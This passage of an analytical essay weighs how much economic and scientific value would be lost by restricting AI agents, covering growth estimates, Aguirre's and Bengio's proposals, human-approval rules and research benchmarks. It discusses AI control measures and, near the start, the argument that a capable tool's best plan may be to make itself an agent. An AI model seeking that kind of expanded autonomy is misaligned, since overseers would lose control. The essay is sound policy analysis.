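Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Tools want to become agents* suggests that a good enough tool's output would reveal some of these losses. Suppose someone asks the tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn it into an agent and let it act. A commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not do this. Armstrong replied that a tool can produce such a plan and then stop, as instructed. But the plan is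 best only if the tool would do the work better or more cheaply than people or other machines, and if no rule forbids it. Letting it manage a three-year clinical trial might save very little. People could also ask for the best plan with agents and the best plan without them, and use the difference to estimate the forgone benefit. Armstrong acknowledged that he had shown only that the argument works in a toy setting, and that finding out how far it applies to real systems would be a much longer project.

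### Where economic growth comes from

Gwern's argument concerns how well a system does a given job, while Erdil and Barnett ask which jobs are worth the most. They were responding to the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all presented faster science as the main or greatest benefit of AI. Erdil has a commercial interest in the answer because he co-founded Mechanize, which the Dwarkesh Podcast describes as a startup dedicated to fully automating work.

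Erdil and Barnett's estimate begins with US labour productivity (output per hour of work), which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of that growth came from capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment and buildings. Another 0.8 percentage points came from growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. In official statistics, private research and development (R&D) accounts for about 0.2 points of TFP growth. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 for public research, based on an earlier academic estimate that it accounts for a quarter of TFP growth. The total is 0.4 points, which is half of TFP growth and about a fifth of labour productivity growth. They attribute the rest of TFP growth to sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

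The fifth is correct arithmetic, but it leaves out part of what research contributes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* explains that the 0.2 points cover only spillovers, the benefits that one firm's research brings to other firms. The firm's own returns belong to a separate account, which treats research as a form of capital, and the total effect includes both. A Bureau of Labor Statistics breakdown for 1987 to 2018 puts the contribution of R&D capital at 0.1 points a year. The estimate for public research has meanwhile fallen slightly. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, the study that Erdil and Barnett relied on, now attribute about a fifth of postwar business TFP growth to government research, or 0.16 points if the same share applies to the later period. The revised total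 is

0.2 + 0.16 + 0.1 = 0.46 points, or about 24% of 1.9

The direct contribution may also be rising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series puts it at 0.3 points in both 2023 and 2024, although the series is volatile, with 0.6 in 2020 and zero in 2021. A quarter is therefore a better estimate than a fifth, but this does not overturn the argument.

A larger problem is how to count capital. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes the standard growth model, in which businesses accumulate capital as output grows, and growth continues only if technology keeps improving. Some of the growth credited to new machines therefore happened because earlier inventions made people richer and made the machines worth buying. If all capital deepening is credited to whatever raised TFP, research's share of growth equals its share of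 TFP growth, which is half on Erdil and Barnett's figures. The one-fifth figure measures how much growth came directly from research, while the half is closer to how much would disappear in the long run without it.

Erdil and Barnett also compare how more labour and more research effort would affect economic output. A 1% increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6%. They think a 1% increase in research effort raises it by roughly a fifth as much. Even if research caused all TFP growth, which they consider an unsupported assumption, they calculate that the increase would be about 0.3%. The US economy spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. They advise anyone who wants to create the most economic value to automate whatever the economy currently pays the most for.

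### What this means without agents

These figures matter because predictors help most directly with research and other work that produces knowledge. Suppose agents would double every source of productivity growth, from 1.9% to 3.8% a year, while predictors alone would double only the 0.4 points due to research. Predictors would then raise growth to 2.3%, capturing 21% of the extra growth possible with agents. If research accounts for half of all growth, they would capture 50%. Neither share is a forecast, because predictors would also help nurses, mechanics and managers with advice, which would raise the share, and might not double the output of research, which would lower it.

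The numbers also measure output, which understates gains in health. Erdil and Barnett's second reason for expecting AI to be used outside research is that companies capture little of the value their research creates. This should reduce research's share of AI revenue, but it doesn't reduce the benefit to the public.

Erdil and Barnett concede that a technology used only to fully automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, which would more than double the recent rate of productivity growth. They deny only that research would be its most valuable use. Someone who wanted most of the benefits without agents could accept this and still expect enormous gains from research, provided that predictors could deliver them.

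A model by two Stanford economists supports their emphasis on ordinary work but suggests that agents might take a long time to pay off. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential:

output = (average over tasks of y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

where y is the amount of each task that gets done and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0.5 and AI makes half of the tasks unlimited while people do the other half as before, output doubles and then stops rising. This is the same ceiling as in Gwern's trading example. Jones and Tonetti call the remaining human tasks "weak links". They estimate that if American businesses had never automated any task beyond those automated by 1950, essentially all of the TFP growth from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared.

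When Jones and Tonetti project their model forward, growth accelerates, but slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. Output per person is very similar for the next 75 years whether people keep a small set of tasks forever or machines eventually take over everything. This suggests that reserving a few tasks for people might reduce output very little for a long time. The result does not extend to a rule reserving every consequential decision, which would cover many more tasks. Jones and Tonetti describe the numbers as very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks businesses had automated.

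### What researchers spend their time on

Erdil and Barnett's second claim is that research needs agents. They took the 14 tasks that a US occupational database lists for medical scientists and judged whether abstract reasoning alone, including writing and coding, would be enough for each. They answered yes for six, including writing articles, applying for grants and advising doctors. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The others included handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples, and planning and directing studies. They found the same pattern when they had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations. They conclude that fully automating research would require systems that can operate computers, coordinate with people, manage long projects and handle physical equipment. They expect AI to have automated many more routine jobs by the time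 such systems exist.

If each of the 14 tasks took the same amount of time, and predictors alone cut the time spent on the six reasoning tasks to zero, a medical scientist would work 1.75 times as fast. This would be a great improvement, but far short of the "country of geniuses" that some AI companies anticipate.

The comparison with agents is less clear, because many of the other tasks require physical work. Neither a software agent nor a predictor can prepare a tissue sample without a technician or a robot. The agent adds coordination: ordering, scheduling, noticing problems and keeping track of a project for months. The classification is also rough. Erdil and Barnett classify planning and directing studies as requiring more than abstract reasoning, but a predictor could do much of the planning, including choosing the experiments. A yes-or-no judgement about automation also leaves out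 scientists working with a predictor, as they would under a restriction on agents.

How much value a restriction on agents would forgo depends partly on how soon agents gain these abilities. The forum post *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15, largely because they disagreed about how hard agency would be to build. Agents have since progressed to software projects that would take a person about a week, which favours the shorter estimate. OpenAI also already has agents doing well-defined research tasks that last a few days, which casts some doubt on the expected order of events.

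### Whether research could still drive the fastest growth

Critics of the Epoch AI article have argued that AI research could be among the first jobs that AI takes over. AI researchers are very expensive, so replacing them would pay even if the first capable agents cost a lot to run. They work on computers, under little regulation, at the same companies that build the agents. They can also fail often, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. The critics accept that broad automation might contribute more to overall growth. But they think research on AI, chips and weapons would matter more for national power, and that automated research could produce better AI, which would speed up research further.

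In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops: AI could improve its own software, design better chips, or help produce more of them. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) think the evidence suggests that the software loop could overcome the tendency for new ideas to become harder to find.

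Growth theory shows what the outcome depends on. In the model that Trammell and Korinek use, technology grows in the long run at

population growth × λ/β

where λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If machines can replace researchers, but production still needs people, the rate becomes

population growth × λ/(β − λ)

A common estimate of λ/β for the whole economy is about one third. With population growth of 1% a year, automating research would then raise long-run technological growth only from 0.33% to 0.5%, although growth could be much faster for a period first. Another estimate, which accounts for the scarcity of the most able researchers, puts λ/β at three fifths, in which case automating research would raise growth from 0.6% to 1.5%. If λ is larger than β, the formula no longer applies, and growth keeps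 accelerating. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates of λ/β above 1 for software and around 5 for semiconductors. They conclude that automating research alone would probably have only a moderate effect on long-run growth, but is more likely to cause a growth explosion than automating production alone. Automating production speeds up growth under a much wider range of assumptions.

If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips available in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. But this number can mislead because it ignores differences in ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that simple models that count researchers this way imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's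 first GPT models.

Erdil and Barnett anticipated much of this criticism. They think AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas, so faster thinking would soon leave researchers waiting for chips. In US manufacturing, the equivalent of σ for labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, they calculate, an acceleration driven only by software would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. The forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports a calculation in which accounting for limited computing power cuts the estimated returns to software research to about a third, below the level needed for an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also lists computing power and data as possible limits, while *The Economics of Recursive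 Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that higher output could pay for more of both.

Barnett has answered the objection that curing diseases is worth more than automating offices by arguing that technological progress does not come from research alone. Laboratories need buildings, instruments, electricity and supplies, and somebody has to manufacture and distribute whatever they invent. Automating that work would speed up science too. This is a fair reply, but it makes the value of scientific discovery hard to separate from the value of ordinary automation, which may come from the discoveries it makes possible.

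The critics are defending the importance of research, but if they are right about AI research, the case for agents becomes stronger. Human approval delays short software experiments the most, so a society without agents would lose most in AI research, where progress might compound. The shortage of computing power would reduce that loss. If experiments have to wait for chips anyway, people can use the time to read the last results and approve the next batch, and an agent that could respond instantly would often have to wait too.

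## Intermediate positions: limited autonomy and human approval

Most people who propose restricting agents would still let some AI systems act on their own. They disagree about which systems, how much a system may do before a person steps in, and how developers may train it, so each proposal would keep a different part of the value that Gwern, Erdil and Barnett attribute to delegation.

### Restricting the combination

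The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would restrict AI systems that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. By strong autonomy he means carrying out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. A system has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones its developers did not train it for, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts. People could keep driverless cars, which are autonomous but not general, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures at expert level but does nothing else.

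The requirements on developers would increase with the number of these properties a system has. A system with two of them would need registration before training and independent safety audits before release. A system with all three would need official approval before training, and its developers would be strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm it did even if they had been careful. Aguirre hopes this will stop companies from building such systems until they can control them, but he does not propose banning them outright. He would ban only models that use more than 10^27 operations in training or run at more than 10^20 operations per second.

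That ban would apply to predictors too. A very large model that only answered questions about biology could exceed the limit, so the proposal would also prevent some benefits that don't require agents.

Aguirre uses "Tool AI" for the AI he wants to keep, including agents that are narrow and controllable. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he claims that it can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". He argues that many of the most capable systems are already narrow, and that the world has plenty of biologists and doctors who would make good use of better tools. He concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but does not estimate the delay. He also expects Tool AI to displace much human labour. If he is right, people could automate much of the ordinary work that Erdil and Barnett consider most valuable without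 building the systems he wants to restrict.

How much of AI's benefit the proposal preserves also depends on how regulators interpret autonomy. Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" long tasks unattended. In 2026, programmers can make the leading models do this by adding a scaffold, and those models are also general and often perform at expert level. On a strict reading, they are autonomous, general and intelligent even when people use them only to answer questions. Aguirre clearly wants to keep intelligent, general question-answering systems, but he exempts passive systems only if they stay passive "even under modest modification". Unless developers could show that their models were safe and controllable, people might lose the best question-answering systems as well as agents.

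### Restricting only the highest level of autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues would allow much more. They object only to the highest level on their scale, at which a model writes and runs its own code. At the level below, people decide which functions the system has, and the system chooses which to use, when and how. An agent at that level could spend a week searching papers, analysing data and booking a laboratory robot for the group studying the rare muscle disease, but it could not build itself a tool that nobody had anticipated.

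Mitchell and colleagues object only to code that goes beyond predefined constraints, so they would probably accept a coding agent that worked only on an isolated copy of a company's software. On this reading, their proposal gives up the least economic value of any discussed here. The restriction would be severe if it covered all code, because coding agents work by writing and running code.

AI will probably become more helpful as its autonomy increases, because it will need less guidance, but its errors will probably also build up over many steps. An agent that gets each step of a 50-step job right 99% of the time will complete the whole job without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.99^50). If a person checks the work after every ten steps, catches 90% of the faulty batches and sends them back until they pass, the chance of a correct result rises to about 95%. With 99.99% accuracy per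 step, the agent would succeed 99.5% of the time without any checks, so the person would add almost nothing.

Human approval can increase the value of an unreliable agent, but a rule requiring approval would not necessarily do so, because people can already choose to check an agent's work. Such a rule reduces the benefit only where people would sensibly have skipped the check. These cases will become more common as agents become more reliable, so the same rule will reduce the benefit more over time.

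### Dividing the work

In a 2019 report, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents and another design molecules. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could eventually cover nearly every task people wanted done. Some services could be agents within their own task, but no single system would need to pursue broad, long-term goals.

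Under this model, AI can still do the same range of tasks, but no single system keeps track of the whole project. A program might order reagents that yesterday's result made unnecessary because no person or other program passed the result on. Dividing the work causes few problems if each service rarely needs information from the others. But in a project that changes direction every day, people might spend much of their time passing on information that a single agent would already have.

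Keep The Future Human includes a similar idea, in which people oversee a combination of AI and traditional software that is highly capable and general only as a whole. Human oversight is essential because, if the components ran a long project together without anyone intervening, the combination would be autonomous as well as highly capable and general, and Aguirre wants to keep those three properties apart.

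Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, sees tools and agents as specialised for different purposes. He thinks most of an AI system's intelligence comes from training it to predict existing data, a very efficient use of computing power. Developers can then adapt the model into a chatbot or an agent with relatively little further training. He estimates that training the predictive model took 99.9% of the computing power behind systems such as GPT-3.5.

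Part of his reasoning is that acting is a slow way to learn. If a model made 3.6 trillion updates and waited one second for the result of an action before each one, training would take about 114,000 years. Developers can run many copies at once, and games or programming tasks return results in much less than a second, so the delay is a smaller obstacle in some fields. Developers have used far more reinforcement learning since GPT-3.5, so the 99.9% figure is probably out of date.

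Even if Barak is right about where intelligence comes from, most of the economic benefit could still depend on the adaptation. The last 0.1% of the computing power turned a system that continued text into a chatbot that ordinary people could use. Barak does not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits, and he accepts that agents are useful and that people do not always need to be in the loop. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), on his blog Windows on Theory, he writes that safety will become critical to usefulness as models become more agentic. This suggests that the benefits of agents depend partly on whether people can trust them with important work. His view implies that predictors would lose little in intelligence, but it is compatible with forgoing a large economic benefit by not building agents.

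### Putting the agency in the scaffold

Bengio and colleagues moved towards an intermediate position in 2026. They still want the Predictor to have no goals, but they now say any agency a system needs can go into "explicit, auditable scaffolding code" around it. Ordinary code would call the Predictor, compare the likely consequences of different actions and choose between them using criteria that people can inspect. The Predictor would also act as a guardrail, checking actions for harm as it checks its own answers.

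The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing. For a probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), and the system refuses to act when

log-odds of harm if it acts − log-odds of harm if it abstains > α

where α is a threshold set in advance. Suppose an action would raise the chance of a serious accident from 0.1% to 0.3%. The difference is about 1.1. But it is also about 1.1 if the chance rises from one in a million to three in a million, so a threshold of 1 would block both actions. Because the guardrail responds to relative increases, a strict threshold could prevent useful actions that carry almost no risk. The forgone benefit would depend on which harms people specified and where they set the threshold, as well as on how good the Predictor was.

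This design makes Scientist AI more useful, but if the scaffold runs unattended, the whole system is an agent. Suppose the predictor alone would deliver 50% of the benefit available with agents, and adding a scaffold that acts on its answers would raise that to 80%. Only 50% would then be available without an agent. Evidence for the 80% figure would support building agents in this particular way rather than doing without them.

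The scaffolded Predictor would comply with a training restriction, because nobody has rewarded it for the outcomes of its actions. It would comply with an execution restriction only if people approved its consequential actions. If the Predictor were as general and intelligent as Bengio hopes, running it unattended would also produce the combination of generality, intelligence and autonomy that Aguirre wants to restrict. Bengio and colleagues say their safety argument covers only the Predictor. They leave open whether agentic scaffolds built on it would be safe, and whether their results would still hold if several Predictors interacted.

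### The unstable line

If a short program can turn a predictor into an agent, the distinction between them may be too weak to support a restriction. The AI researcher Raymond Douglas, posting as Raymond D, raised this objection in a comment on the forum post announcing the 2025 Scientist AI paper. He pointed out that a network trained to classify chess moves by quality becomes a player once someone treats its outputs as moves. He added that even a language model can be described as merely predicting the next word, so the fact that a system looks non-agentic from some perspective reveals little about it.

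Researchers had already built something close to his example. They used the chess program Stockfish to score positions from 10 million human games, trained networks to predict the scores, and had the networks play the moves they rated highest. The networks' strength depends entirely on the quality of these predictions, but they were trained on scores from a program that already played extremely well. Nobody has a comparable program for scoring every decision in a drug project, so it may be harder for a predictor to match an agent there.

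Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to reach a goal and telling it what happened after each action. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the proposal, concludes that nothing in the model guarantees it will stay non-agentic, so this depends on people's commitment not to add a scaffold. Raymond D thought people might even create an agent by accident, without a feedback loop, if the predictor's answers regularly affected the world. Another participant gave the example of asking a predictor what code to put into a robot and then installing that code.

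Matt MacDermott, a co-author of Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper, replied that the differences in training still matter, even though they are differences of degree. In his view, developers are more likely to create a dangerous agent when they reward a system more for outcomes, measure those outcomes over a longer period, and link its actions and observations more tightly. He placed a system trained to raise a company's share price by taking many actions every second for years at one extreme, language models trained by reinforcement learning many steps below it, and a predictor trained only on the accuracy of its answers at the other extreme. He added that people could still add a scaffold to the predictor, but could also choose not to.

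MacDermott also rejected the stronger claim that any predictor becomes an agent once people act on its advice. An agent selects its outputs to bring about an outcome, so its outputs depend on how people will respond. A predictor designed only to be accurate should give the same answer however people plan to use it, unless the prediction is self-fulfilling. A doctor who asks how likely a drug is to cause liver damage should get the same number whether she intends to prescribe it or ban it.

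Raymond D agreed that there is a spectrum and that Bengio's proposals probably push systems away from agency, but he expected the safeguards to fail at superhuman levels of capability. His later post *Optimisation* distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions about how to achieve an outcome from behaviour selected because it achieved that outcome. A predictor in a loop can have plenty of the first kind but would lack the second, which includes skills such as gripping an object, where practice may succeed even if no one can predict what will work.

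Raymond D and MacDermott were mainly arguing about safety. Another participant in the discussion under Bengio and colleagues' post asked whether a given amount of computing power would provide the same ability to "cure cancer" at every point on the spectrum. The participant suspected that it would provide more in more agentic systems, but thought it might take experiments to find out. If the suspicion is correct, people without agents would have to accept less capable AI or pay for more computing power, which a cap such as Aguirre's could prevent.

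### Planning and booking a clinical trial

Suppose the group studying the muscle disease has found a promising drug and wants to test it on patients. Someone has to design the trial, choose hospitals, book scanners and nurses, and deal with problems as they arise. Each restriction would divide this work differently:

| Task | Training restriction | Execution restriction | Combination restriction |
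|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the trial | A predictor compares designs | Any model drafts a design, and people approve it | A general model advises but does not act |
| Booking appointments | A scaffold books them, using the predictor's estimates | An agent prepares bookings, and a coordinator approves them | A narrow scheduling agent books them |
| Responding to a side effect | The scaffold can act within fixed rules | An agent proposes a response, and a doctor decides | The scheduler alerts a doctor, who consults the general model |

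All of the restrictions would keep most of the value of better planning, as long as the permitted model was good enough. For a trial that compares the average results of two groups, the usual formula for the number of patients is

patients per group = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

where σ is how much results vary between patients and δ is the size of effect the researchers want to be able to detect. The 15.7 gives them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, with a 5% risk of a false positive if the drug does nothing. If δ is half of σ, they need 63 patients per group, or 126 in total. Suppose the model recommends a more consistent way to measure muscle strength, which reduces σ by 20%. They then need 41 per group, or 82 in total. If hospitals can recruit four patients a month, recruitment takes 20.5 months instead of 31.5.

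Approving the bookings would take much less time than this saves. With 126 patients making ten visits each, a coordinator who spent two minutes approving each booking would spend 42 hours over the whole trial. Delay would be a worse problem, because another department might take a scanner slot while the booking waited for approval. The coordinator could avoid this by approving a rule in advance, such as "book any free slot within three days of the planned visit", but that might not satisfy an execution restriction if each booking counted as consequential. Either way, ethics committees and doctors would still make many of the most important decisions, as they do in trials without AI.

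Under a training restriction, the system could do the booking unattended. The scaffold might generate several emails to a hospital, use the predictor to choose the one most likely to secure a slot, and send it. This is a small example of how a predictor queried in a loop can steer events. The system would probably work for routine bookings. But the restriction would prevent developers from rewarding the predictor for running successful trials, so it might handle unusual problems worse than an agent trained that way.

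A combination restriction would allow narrow agents to handle routine work without approval. Aguirre would also impose lower liability on a general assistant with limited abilities, which could phone patients and reschedule their appointments. But information from one task can matter for another. A patient who asks to postpone a visit because her legs feel weak might be reporting a side effect. A scheduling program might record only the new date, while a general agent with medical expertise might notice the symptom, check whether other patients had reported it and alert a doctor. People could tell the scheduler to forward any mention of symptoms, but they would have to anticipate the problem first.

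Aguirre suggests that fully general AI could manage a research hospital's clinical trials, as well as diagnose patients, design treatments and schedule staff. It could do this for several hospitals at once, at a fraction of the current cost. The combination restriction would prevent this integration unless developers won approval for such a system. The loss might be modest for a single trial, because automating appointment booking would not make patients recover faster. A health system running thousands of trials could save far more staff time, and might be able to afford trials that nobody would otherwise run.

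### Where the positions differ on the facts

Supporters of these positions could agree about the value of health and economic growth and still disagree about how much progress on either a restriction would prevent. One reason is that nobody knows how much ability comes from training on outcomes. If Barak is right that most of the intelligence comes from prediction, a predictor in a good scaffold should do nearly as well as an agent. Gwern would expect a larger gap, especially in work that involves controlling something. Researchers could test this by training a predictor and an agent with the same amount of computing power and giving them the same long projects.

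Drexler's and Aguirre's proposals depend more on how well several limited systems can share a job, since they need the losses from passing work between systems to be small. Erdil and Barnett's emphasis on coordination and long projects suggests that these losses could be large, at least until people reorganise their work to suit narrower systems. Proposals that require human approval depend mainly on how many decisions need a person and how often that person catches an error the system would have missed.

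The benefit lost also depends on how long the restriction lasts. MacDermott suggests that people might keep AI as a tool only temporarily, while they use it to solve the safety problems of agents. Keep The Future Human similarly argues that people could delay more powerful AI until they can build it safely and still get most of its benefits. If predictors can help solve those problems within ten years, the loss is mostly ten years of slower progress, although people who die waiting for a cure would never benefit from it. If they can't, a temporary restriction could become permanent, and any difference in growth rates would continue to compound.

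## Scientific discovery and medicine: which steps need an agent

A research project involves posing a question and a hypothesis, choosing an experiment, carrying it out, analyzing the results, and checking the conclusion. At each step, an agent may be necessary because people using a predictor could not do the work in a reasonable time. It may instead only make the work faster, or only save people some effort without much affecting what they find or when.

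Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a scale for comparing these cases. It divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. At level 2, AI speeds up parts of a task that a person directs and reviews. At level 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction, and at level 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. An AI adviser can probably reach level 3, so restricting agents would mostly forgo the research gains from levels 4 and 5.

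Many of today's language models learned partly from rewards for correct answers, so their results may not hold for models whose training is restricted, even if the results come from using today's models only as advisers.

### Hypotheses and questions

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of a protein from its sequence, is the clearest success for prediction alone. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured, and on some of its own confident predictions. They did not reward it for the outcomes of actions, and it takes no actions, so it would comply with all three restrictions. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a blind test on structures that the organisers had kept secret. AlphaFold's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96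 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Scientists can now look up predictions for over 200 million proteins, whereas measuring a single structure can take months or years.

The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, estimated in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Productive laboratories may have adopted it sooner, so AlphaFold may not account for the whole difference. The figure also counts structures, which are several steps away from treatments. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and concluded that the predictions are valuable hypotheses that speed up measurement but do not replace it. A group that wants ten thousand predictions can get them with a short script, so an agent is convenient but not necessary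 at this step.

Language models can produce more general hypotheses. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes Google's system for this. A scientist states a research goal in plain language. Copies of the Gemini 2.0 model then generate hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and revise the best ones. The scientist receives a ranked list with suggested experiments. Microbiologists at Imperial College London asked the system how a family of genetic elements spreads between species of bacteria. After two days, its top answer matched their own unpublished result, which had taken years of laboratory work. The system could read one of their earlier papers, which contained an important part of the answer.

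The co-scientist is internally a group of agents, since it works for days without anyone approving its steps, but to the scientist using it, it only answers a question. A patient person could get something similar from a predictor by asking for hypotheses, then criticisms, then comparisons, so agents speed up this work but aren't necessary for it. An execution restriction would hardly affect the system, because nothing it does has consequences until a scientist acts on its list of hypotheses.

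Models are weaker at deciding which questions are worth asking. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) reports that agents asked for new physics problems dwell on details that people may find uninteresting, and that they are poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. Both observations come from the researchers' own experience and have not been measured. The physicist Matthew Schwartz describes a similar experience in *Claude-shaped science* (2026). He used Anthropic's model Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude then found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often correct but unremarkable until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

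Anthropic tested this kind of judgement by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which of each pair experienced researchers preferred. It estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Its model Fable 5 did best of those tested, but scored only 60% with maximum reasoning effort, compared with about 50% for guessing. The test did not require models to act, so a lack of autonomy cannot explain the gap. For now, people have to choose the important questions with or without agents, so restricting agents sacrifices little benefit at this step. It would sacrifice more if models turned out to acquire good judgement mainly by running projects and seeing how they end, as Gwern's argument about learning from action would suggest.

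### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated choosing experiments from carrying them out. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test, called the Researcher, described experiments in words and interpreted the results. A second model, the Coder, wrote the programs and ran them on a single chip. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in score reflect the Researcher's choices. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

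They measured efficiency with experimental computing time:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it would typically need about 17 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the best expert 40 hours. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and a run with an expert cost $9,123, most of it salary.

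The Researcher was an agent, since no person approved its experiments, but it contributed only text. A person could have read each proposal, passed it on and brought back the report. The multiplier is based only on the time the chip is busy, so this would not have changed it unless the delays had used up the 120 hours allowed for the whole run. The advantage in choosing experiments therefore came from judgement that an adviser could also supply. Automating the loop saved calendar time and somebody's attention.

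Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a single agent that did everything. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it worked through the separate Coder and 0.80 when it wrote and ran its own code. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the data are also compatible with a substantial advantage for either arrangement. The single agent cost about half as much, $101 a run instead of $190. This is some of the best evidence on Drexler's idea of dividing work between limited systems. In these tasks, dividing the work cost more money but did not measurably harm the results. The comparison does not test doing without agents, because both arrangements relied on an agent to write the code.

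In a part of the study that bears more directly on predictors, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and the earlier results from the same runs, then asked them to predict the scores. If a model can predict a result, researchers can save the computing time needed to run the experiment. Always guessing that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.61 on the study's scale, and random variation between repeated runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and on the current trend models would close 90% of it in 2030.

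These problems were easier than real research in one important way, because every proposal received a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the fall could be due to chance, but a fall is what one would expect. Models also rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied, which the strongest experts did at the start. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component without precedent in the literature in the models' 540 final submissions or in the experts' submissions.

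Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, so these results might not hold if training were restricted. The study shows that, for choosing experiments, agents are cheaper and more convenient than an adviser whose suggestions people relay, and faster when experiments are short, but it does not show that agents are necessary.

### Calculations

Once researchers have chosen a calculation, a model can often do all of it. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. One is to find when information begins to escape from a particular kind of black hole. To solve it, a physicist would find a paper on a similar case in five dimensions, adapt the equations to four, write a program to solve them numerically, and interpret the output. This took a co-author of the original paper about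 a day and would have taken other experts several.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for less than $3 each. Several of its answers appeared wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions. Astra worked as an agent that could search the web and write and run programs. Without web search it still solved 46, which suggests that it had memorised much of the physics literature.

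Neither version of the test shows how well Astra would do without running programs, so the scores don't directly measure the value of agency. Astra wrote about 18,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem but took in about 730,000, nearly all of them text it had already processed. This suggests that it worked in many short rounds, running a script, looking at the output and trying again. A physicist could run each script and paste the output back, and would probably get the same answers, but might spend an afternoon on a problem instead of two minutes. Chandra and colleagues think that human feedback would substantially improve even the weakest models they tested, which solved between 42% and 54% of the problems.

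An agent is therefore faster here. The difference is modest for a single calculation but grows with the length of the job. The former physicist Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to do a particle physics calculation that researchers knew how to do in principle but that seemed to require too much labour. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that Claude did it within a month. In another test, agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs, and Opus 5.5 beat the experts' versions on 86 of 100 (*Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions*, EconoTimes, 2026). Without an agent, someone would have to relay messages for up to 12 hours for each program, which few people would want to do.

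### The mathematical proofs of 2026

AI systems proved several famous theorems in 2026, and the amount of autonomous work behind them varied enormously:

| Result | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Ten results in mathematics and computer science (August) | Found the arguments, using about $2,000 of tokens in all, and formalised them | Selected the problems and prepared manuscripts with the model |
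| Breakdown of the Euler equations for fluids (September) | Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours | Set the problem |
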